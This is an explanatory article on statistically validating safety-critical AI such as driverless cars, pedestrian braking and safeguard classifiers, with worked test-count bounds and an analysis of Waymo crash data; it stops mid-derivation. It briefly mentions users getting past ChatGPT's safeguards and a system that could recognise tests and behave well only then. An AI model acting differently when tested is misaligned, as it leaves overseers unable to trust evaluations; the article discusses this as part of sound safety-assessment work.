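# Statistical validation of safety-critical AI with broad, diverse and multi-sensor tests

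## What is being validated, and what a statistical claim says

Statistical validation means testing a system on a sample of the situations it will meet in use, and inferring from the results how often it will fail. Software engineers were already treating test inputs as a sample from real use before modern AI. The approach matters more for learned systems because developers use machine learning where nobody can program the function directly, so there is usually no full specification to check the finished product against (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*).

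Three kinds of system serve as examples. A driverless car is an AI that controls something dangerous. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a protective AI component. A person drives, and the system brakes if it detects someone in the road and the driver does not react. A safeguard classifier screens the inputs or outputs of another AI model, here a language model, and blocks the harmful ones.

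### Failures, scenarios and the failure probability

A failure is an outcome that the assessor has defined as unsafe, and the definition has to come before the tests. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. A collision involves both the vehicle and the pedestrian, so the tests have to cover the two together. Some definitions are exact, such as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

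Harmful text is harder to define. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says participants agreed that the same action can be a nuisance in one setting and a catastrophe in another. An assessor of a safeguard classifier therefore has to write down which answers count as harmful, and a stricter list raises the measured failure rate even if the classifier doesn't change.

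A scenario, written x, is one test case that unfolds over time: the surroundings, the other actors and what each of them does. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work, for example city streets in dry weather. Some scenarios in that domain occur every day and others once in a decade. The operational profile captures this by giving each scenario a probability p(x). Let f(x) equal 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it passes. The failure probability θ is the average of f over the profile:

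θ = Σ p(x) · f(x)

The sum runs over all scenarios in the domain, and becomes an integral where scenarios vary continuously. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as the same average. Bensalem and colleagues formulate this average for a neural network and identify it with the probability of failure on demand in the established safety standard IEC 61508.

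θ therefore depends on both the system and the profile. The same braking system has a different θ on a motorway than outside a school. The profile can also depend on the system under test. He and colleagues distinguish conditions such as weather, which are unaffected by the system, from adversarial conditions, which respond to it. For example, people trying to get past a safeguard classifier repeat whatever wording worked last time, so the profile shifts towards inputs on which the classifier fails. For adversarial conditions, He and colleagues suggest evaluating the risk in a reasonable worst case.

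### Three aims of testing

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that are all called safety validation. Falsification looks for any scenario with f(x) = 1. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the scenario with the largest p(x) among those with f(x) = 1. Failure probability estimation computes θ.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pedestrian-braking system fails when someone in dark clothing steps out from behind a van at night, which happens in 1 of every 100,000 scenarios. Suppose it also fails in 200 more unusual situations, each with a probability of one in a million. Falsification might return any of the 201 failures, while most-likely failure analysis returns the van scenario. The total failure probability, θ, is 0.00021, or about 1 in 4,800, so repairing only the van scenario would reduce the risk by less than 5%.

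Falsification is popular because it needs no operational profile and gives engineers a failure to fix. But *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the search tends to converge on a single failure and does not explore the rest. Falsification is also almost certain to find a failure for a car in a city. Anthony Corso, the survey's lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash".

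Corso and colleagues allow two grounds for calling a system safe: no failure found after adequate exploration, or a failure probability below an acceptable threshold. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) repeats both for ships. Only the second is a claim about risk. In the ship study, a learning algorithm steers several vessels to try to cause a collision with a ship that carries a collision-avoidance system. The number of collisions it produces is useful to the system's designers, but it does not measure how often collisions will happen at sea, because real crews do not steer that way.

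Estimating θ can also serve the other two aims. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method that maps where failures lie and how probable each one is also finds individual failures in the process, and can then identify the most likely one. But when Corso and colleagues surveyed nine available tools, only two went beyond falsification and only one estimated probabilities, according to Stanford HAI.

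### Proof for every case, a proven bound, and a test record

A more ambitious alternative to estimating safety by testing is to prove the system safe. He and colleagues compare three kinds of assurance. Provable deterministic safety is a proof that f(x) = 0 in every scenario. Provable probabilistic safety is a proof that θ is below a chosen threshold, which allows some scenarios to fail. Empirical evaluation is a large number of tests, mostly in simulation. It can estimate θ with a confidence interval, but the estimate is for a simulated car on a simulated street, and He and colleagues warn that it may understate the real risk. A proven bound on θ would have to account for the difference between simulation and reality.

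Many test records do not contain an estimate. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, produces a list of what they found. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. That work no doubt removed many faults, but without a profile and a rule for drawing the tests, it could not support an estimate of the faults that remained.

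An engineer can analyse the weights of a small neural network and prove that a property holds for all inputs in a given range, but this is much harder for large networks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes algorithms that split the problem into cases, where the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the splitting. According to the report, current methods are orders of magnitude short of handling the perception models in use, and scaling them up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) is infeasible. This assessment relies on results up to 2023, and research has continued since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still compares tools on scalability and speed,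 which suggests that size remains a central obstacle.

Open surroundings also make proof difficult. Much of this work proves that a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of an image change slightly. Fog changes them much more, and nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" that a proof could start from. He and colleagues know of no driverless car that has been shown to be free of crashes in real traffic. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real application, since failures are so easy to find. If they are right, faster computers will not help with the strongest form of proof, because the statement to be proved is false.

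Dalrymple and colleagues give the fullest reply in defence of formal guarantees. They propose systems with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification. The proof holds relative to the world model, which may contain uncertainty and should err on the side of caution. They count a sound upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and they value partial results such as verified sensors or a proven limit on where a vehicle can go. They point out that testing also relies on a strong assumption, that test inputs resemble those in use. A system able to recognise a test could behave well only during tests.

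Both camps accept a bound on θ and need assumptions about the world, which narrows their disagreement considerably. He and colleagues object mainly to the explicit models used to get from those assumptions to the bound. A traffic model loose enough to cover every unusual case tends to give a bound too high to be useful, while a tighter model may leave cases out. They would rather sample scenarios from a model learned from data, though they concede that there is not yet a general method for doing this on complex systems while controlling its errors.

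AI may make formal proof easier. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. A language model can propose many proofs, and its mistakes do no harm because a conventional program checks each one. The checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification, however, and language models have a weaker record at writing specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on AI agents built from language models, finds that translations of ordinary language into formal rules are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning. None of the approaches it covers was at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in meaning and compatible with useful work. Easier proofs would therefore help most where people already know how to state what they want, which is probably not the case for a city street.

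He and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by choosing a region of scenarios in which formal methods can prove f(x) = 0 and bounding the risk outside it by sampling. For pedestrian braking, engineers might prove that the car stops in time whenever the detector reports a person at a sufficient distance, and use tests to bound how often the detector fails to do so.

### What 95% confidence means

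A bound that comes from sampling consists of a limit on θ and the confidence with which the tests support that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest case. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same conditions is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile is an independent scenario, a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failure about 37% of the time, so the record supports the limit with only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without failure.

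Confidence is a property of the test procedure. If a regulator accepts the claim "below one failure per million miles" only after three million miles without a failure, a car that does not meet this limit will pass at most about 5% of the time.

A claim with 95% confidence means that a car which exceeds the failure limit had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a car which passed has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose the limit is one failure per million miles, and a hundred makers submit cars that all fail slightly more often than that. About five will pass, and the claim that they meet the limit will be false for all five, even though the procedure worked as promised. To estimate from the test record how likely a particular car is to be safe enough, the regulator also needs some prior judgement about the cars that makers submit.

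The remaining 5% covers only bad luck in the draw of scenarios. It does not account for a profile that was wrong from the start or that changes later. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, in which case the three million miles would no longer represent current traffic.

### Target rates

The limit should be lower when the potential harm is more severe. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity. A failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (once in a billion hours) or less. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for one that would seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for one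 that would significantly reduce safety margins.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a target for accidents caused by aircraft systems. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, these systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million hours, and the objective became fewer than one. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the target rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. That limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

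He and colleagues cite 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. For driverless cars they give a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. These figures have different units, and none can be used directly as a limit on θ. Suppose a pedestrian-braking system has a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and meets a relevant scenario once every 100 hours of driving. The target for θ is then 10⁻⁵ per scenario. If the system meets a relevant scenario every hour, the target for θ is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times stricter.

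Aircraft makers normally calculate the probability that several faults occur together, and do not have to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by flying for billions of hours. The rules separately forbid designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. The FAA calls its numbers guidelines. It considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable, because the analysis is itself uncertain.

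## Bounding the failure rate from a count of tests

The three million miles without failure in the driverless-car example come from a short calculation that applies to tests of any kind. Suppose a system fails on a randomly drawn scenario with probability θ. It passes one scenario with probability 1 − θ, and n independent scenarios in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of θ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

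(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3/θ

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ when θ is small. After n tests without a failure, the 95% bound on θ is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure by the exact formula, or 30,000 by the rule of three. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, so a pedestrian-braking target of 10⁻⁷ per scenario would take about 30 million scenarios. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, since the factor rises only from 3.0 to 4.6 and 30,000 tests become about 46,000. An assessor who already has good evidence about the system may need fewer tests.

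A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 scenarios, a system that fails once in 20,000 is twice as safe as required, yet it would complete 30,000 scenarios without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a system ten times safer than required would fail this test about one time in four.

### Records that contain failures

The same reasoning extends to a record with k failures in n tests. The upper limit is now the value of θ at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

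Σ C(n, i) · θⁱ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, named after two statisticians, and with k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure bound. When tests are many and failures rare, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives almost the same limit with less arithmetic. For one failure in 100 tests, the Clopper-Pearson limit is 4.66% and the Poisson limit 4.74%. The Poisson limit is a fixed number divided by n:

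| Failures seen | 95% upper limit on θ | Limit after 30,000 tests | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 |

The limit moves closer to the observed rate as the number of failures grows. Ten failures give a limit of 17.0/n, which is 1.7 times the observed rate, and a hundred give 118/n. Good systems are also more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. If the assessor runs 169,600 scenarios and accepts up to ten failures, the limit is still 1 in 10,000, but the system that fails once in 20,000 scenarios now passes about three times in four.

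The assessor has to fix the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance. Suppose a developer plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure, and extends the run to 47,400 because the table permits one failure at that length. This gives the system two chances to pass. If its failure rate θ is exactly 1 in 10,000, it passes 7.6% of the time, so the actual confidence is about 92%, not the claimed 95%.

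These are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% above the limit. Published crash statistics usually give a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% at each end. The upper end of that interval is a little higher, at 3.69/n for a record with no failures.

### Assumptions

All of these limits assume that the scenarios come from the operational profile, θ stays constant, the assessor recognises every failure, and the tests are independent.

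A small gap in the profile can make the bound far too low. Suppose heavy snow makes up 1% of the scenarios a car will meet, and none of the 30,000 tests include it. If the car always fails in heavy snow, its θ is at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the supposed bound, but the test results would be the same as if it handled snow safely.

If θ changes during the tests, the bound applies to its average over those tests. If the tests span several software versions, the bound therefore applies to their average failure rate, and the version now in use may fail more often than that average.

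If a grader misses some failures, the bound must be divided by the fraction it catches. Suppose a grader checks a language model's answers and overlooks one harmful answer in five. If it reports no harmful answers in 30,000 tests, the 3/n limit applies only to the failures it would have caught, which are 80% of the total. The limit on θ is therefore 3/(0.8 × 30,000), or 1 in 8,000.

Independence is the assumption that large data sets most easily break. A developer might test a pedestrian detector on a million camera frames, taken from 1,000 drives of 1,000 frames each. The frames from one drive share the same weather, the same streets and the same lens, so a fault that affects one of them probably affects others. The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

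effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of frames, m is the number per drive, and ρ is the correlation between failures on two frames of the same drive. ρ is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if a drive's frames all pass or all fail together. With ρ = 0.1, the million frames are equivalent to 1,000,000/100.9, or about 9,900 independent ones. If no frame fails, the test supports an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 3,300. Treating the frames as independent would give 1 in 333,000.

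To see where the loss comes from, suppose the lens is dirty on a few drives, and the detector fails on one frame in ten on those drives, which produces a correlation of about 0.1. A hundred frames from an affected drive would almost certainly reveal the fault, so the other 900 add very little. But the developer has only 1,000 drives from which to estimate how often the lens is dirty. By the rule of three, at most about 3 drives in 1,000 are affected. Since one frame in ten fails on those drives, the limit on the failure rate is about 3 frames in 10,000, which is again about 1 in 3,300.

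Adding more drives would help more than making each drive longer. Ten frames from each of the 1,000 drives are equivalent to about 5,300 independent frames. Taking more frames per drive can't raise that total above 10,000, but doubling the number of drives doubles the total.

The formula describes the precision of an average and is only a guide to a zero-failure bound, because different patterns of clustering can have the same ρ. A record without failures also contains no evidence of how failures cluster, so assessors have to estimate ρ from an earlier version or a similar system. A cautious assessor can count drives instead. If the drives are independent, a thousand drives without a failure support the claim that fewer than 3 drives in 1,000 contain a failure, however failures cluster within a drive.

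### Miles needed to match human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research institute, applies these calculations to driverless cars, treating each mile as a test. It compares them with US traffic in 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the same confidence would require only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

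These distances are minimums because they assume no failures. By the limits in the table above, a single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. A count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95% interval extends above and below the estimate by a fraction 1.96/√x of its value. Reducing this fraction to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, the hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

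Kalra and Paddock then ask how far the cars must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate is 20% lower, a test at 95% confidence needs about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the improvement is 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles, nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same fleet.

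Their formula for improvements uses a normal approximation, which they recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. The formula fails for very large improvements. For a death rate 90% below the human one, it gives about 70 million miles, but their own calculation requires 275 million even for a fleet with no deaths. An exact Poisson test requires about 435 million miles and allows at most one death.

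The human benchmark is also uncertain, but Kalra and Paddock leave this uncertainty out to find the shortest possible distances. The benchmark comes from a single year, and the US death rate had fallen by then from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Police records also miss many injuries and crashes. In test drives, a trained operator usually takes over before an impending failure, so developers have to judge what the car would have done, and the failure count is also an estimate.

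In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND study does not cite the earlier aerospace work by Butler and Finelli or by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same thread, Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, called the study dated and said that others had since explored the limits of such calculations. The study's arithmetic still holds under its assumptions.

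Fleets have grown since Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by driving before release, partly because they knew of no fleet as large as a hundred cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, now carries passengers in several US cities. By June 2026, according to Waymo (2026), its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in deaths would still take more than 50 years. This evidence is also gathered after release, while the public shares the road with the cars.

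### Waymo's record of serious injuries

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of a growing fleet's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 so far in 2026. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and 82 of the 186 happened while the Waymo was standing still. Crashes per distance driven fell over the same period, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

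Waymo's latest published figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone occurred at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, 95% below the human benchmark of 0.21. The benchmark uses police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

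A 94.8% reduction, or 55 fewer serious crashes, implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For 3 events, the two-sided 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, and even the upper end is 85% below the human benchmark.

With so few events, the classification of each one matters. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks it as unknown if it could not obtain the report. Three more serious crashes would double the rate to about 0.02. That would still be about 90% below the benchmark, so a few doubtful cases would not change the overall result. The difference would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high.

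The results for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. It drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well under the local benchmark of 0.15. It drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where the upper limit of 0.35 is above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over that distance, so a count of zero is not very surprising. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, puts more weight on the consistency of the results across locations, which is reasonable when the counts in each are small.

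The interval also assumes that crashes are independent. Cars that share software can share a fault, and a bad update could cause several serious crashes in a week. Poisson limits allow for chance variation around a steady rate, not for a change in the rate such as this.

### Deaths

Waymo does not test its death rate separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 271.3 million miles is about 3. By the RAND calculation, even zero deaths over that distance would not quite give 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate.

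The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, apparently none of them Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a crash between at least five vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killed one person. Infobae dates it to January 2025 and attributes it to a Tesla driver. In Arizona, also in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas, which is outside the five areas in Waymo's figures.

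Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the national average, but the 95% upper limit is 2.3, about twice the average. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate well below or well above that of human drivers. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, so its serious crashes include fatal ones that other drivers caused. The benchmark treats human drivers the same way, so a driver whose stationary car is hit from behind counts as involved in a crash. A fleet that never caused a crash would still have a crash rate above zero on this measure, because other people would hit its vehicles.

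Counting only the deaths that a car caused would apparently reduce Waymo's count to zero, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But the human rate would also have to exclude deaths that the driver did not cause. That would lower the benchmark and increase the number of miles needed to show that Waymo beats it.

Waymo's measure also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed, for example by making another driver swerve. Police data leave out human drivers in that position too, so the comparison is consistent but omits this kind of harm on both sides.

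Evidence on deaths will therefore take time. If a fleet's death rate were half the national average, an exact Poisson test would need about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 4 million miles a week, that is more than eight years of driving, although a growing fleet would need less. In the meantime, the serious-injury figures, which include deaths, are the closest substitute. Using them to claim that deaths are also rarer assumes that driverless cars reduce fatal crashes about as much as other serious ones, and there is not yet enough data to confirm that.

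### The insurers' comparison and its critics

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, released a comparison from outside the company. In the preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports that companies had to send to the federal road-safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also excluded two incomplete reports, which left 736 crashes.

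Companies had to report almost any contact during this period. But people never report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The three researchers therefore read the descriptions of all 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

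Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.25 to 0.40, a reduction of 60% to 75%.

The difference in crash counts does not harm the comparison, though Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that it sets 89 Waymo crashes, including those with a safety driver, against more than 24 million police-reported crashes nationwide. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, and 64 crashes are enough to estimate its rate to within about a quarter. In Waymo's example, which uses an earlier record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, adding human data beyond 100 million miles hardly changes the interval.

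Jalopnik's other objection, to the cleaning of the data, is more serious, because the result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to remove. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in total, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Comparing those rates would be unfair, since the Waymo figure includes every crash, however minor, while the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police. The researchers set aside 308 minor Waymo crashes, but if human drivers would have reported 139 of those to the police, the two rates would be equal.

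This seems unlikely. Across all companies, the files mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report. At that rate, about 49 of Waymo's 308 such crashes would have involved police. Adding them back gives about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The reduction therefore looks real, but its size is quite uncertain.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, at 3.60 per million miles against 3.48. IIHS gives the difference as 4% and the preprint as 3%, because of rounding. Waymo's rate is based on 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, and its 95% interval of 0.4 to 13 per million miles is too wide to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the human one. In San Francisco, 25 crashes gave a rate 35% below the human one, with an interval from about 4% to 58% below.

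Part of the dispute is about which human drivers to compare with. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland, where Waymo was not operating. They found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Differences in the years covered may also contribute to the gap.

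The two methods nevertheless give similar overall reductions in injury crashes, 81% for Teoh and colleagues and 82% for Waymo. This may be partly luck, because the methods also differ in how Waymo's injuries are counted. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% would fall to about 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by city.

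Road types are harder to match. Both comparisons exclude freeways, so neither supports any claim about them. On the remaining roads, nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives mostly on slow streets, the lower speeds may explain some of the reduction in injuries. But dense city districts tend to have more crashes per mile, so a benchmark for the whole urban area would understate the human crash rate in those districts. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit in enough detail to settle this. Mileage by time of day is missing too, although 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

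Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody on board. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. However, airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of crashes with an inflated airbag in any vehicle was 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury rate.

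The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which injury claims for its cars were 90% lower than for recent human-driven models and 92% lower than for all human-driven cars. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference. Neither comparison isolates sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below the human average does not make a driverless service "safe".

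In the IIHS data, cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, were in 50 crashes serious enough to report, and cars from Amazon's Zoox were in 10. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a failure rate from those counts.

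## Adding prior evidence to the test record

By the rule of three, a system must run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 set out this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure, which would take 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

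Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without a failure. They calculated that the observer should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Establishing an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, and a certifier would want much better than an even chance.

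Repairing faults during the tests does not make the required testing time practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed faults from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair removes less risk than the one before, and the next fault takes longer to find.

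Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day could meet the target after 1.3 years of tests at a tenth of a second each. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real use. Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that judges its results could be trusted.

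Aviation authorities deal with the problem by asking for evidence of good development practice instead of a software failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini considered that evidence insufficient. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs greater reliability has to get it from separate safety systems. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence about it.

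### Updating a belief on failure-free tests

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine other evidence with a test record. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value of θ is before the tests. After n passes, the assessor multiplies the prior by (1 − θ)ⁿ, the chance of passing them all, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

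posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · (1 − θ)ⁿ

The posterior gives the probability that this particular system meets its limit, which a classical confidence bound does not.

Assessors who claim no prior knowledge often use one of two standard priors. The uniform prior treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on θ is 3.0/n with the uniform prior and 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. Reaching a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 failure-free tests with the uniform prior and 19,200 with the Jeffreys prior. With ten failures, the limits would be 17.0/n and 16.3/n, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

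Neither prior describes what anyone believes about a system that is ready for testing. The probability that θ is below 1 in 10,000 is only 1 in 10,000 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 160 under the Jeffreys prior.

A prior based on real knowledge can be much more favourable, but then nearly all the confidence in the system may come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and that has run for a thousand hours without a failure. One prior that leads to a 50% chance after this test already gives the system a 46% chance before it.

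### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, but an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as being 90% sure that θ is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the system meets the target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that this prior puts all its probability on two values of θ.

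Call the assessor's belief b, the failure probability it refers to ε, and the target L. Here ε is 1 in 100,000 and L is 1 in 10,000. If no test fails, the worst prior follows in three steps:

- It puts nothing between ε and L, because a system in that range would meet the target and so raise the final confidence.
- It puts the whole of b on ε itself. Among the values that fit the belief, this is the one least likely to pass n tests.
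- It puts the remaining 1 − b just above L. Among the values that miss the target, this is the one most likely to pass.

The probability that the system meets the target, after n passes, is then at least

b(1 − ε)ⁿ / [b(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − L)ⁿ]

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Setting the expression to 0.95 and solving for n gives

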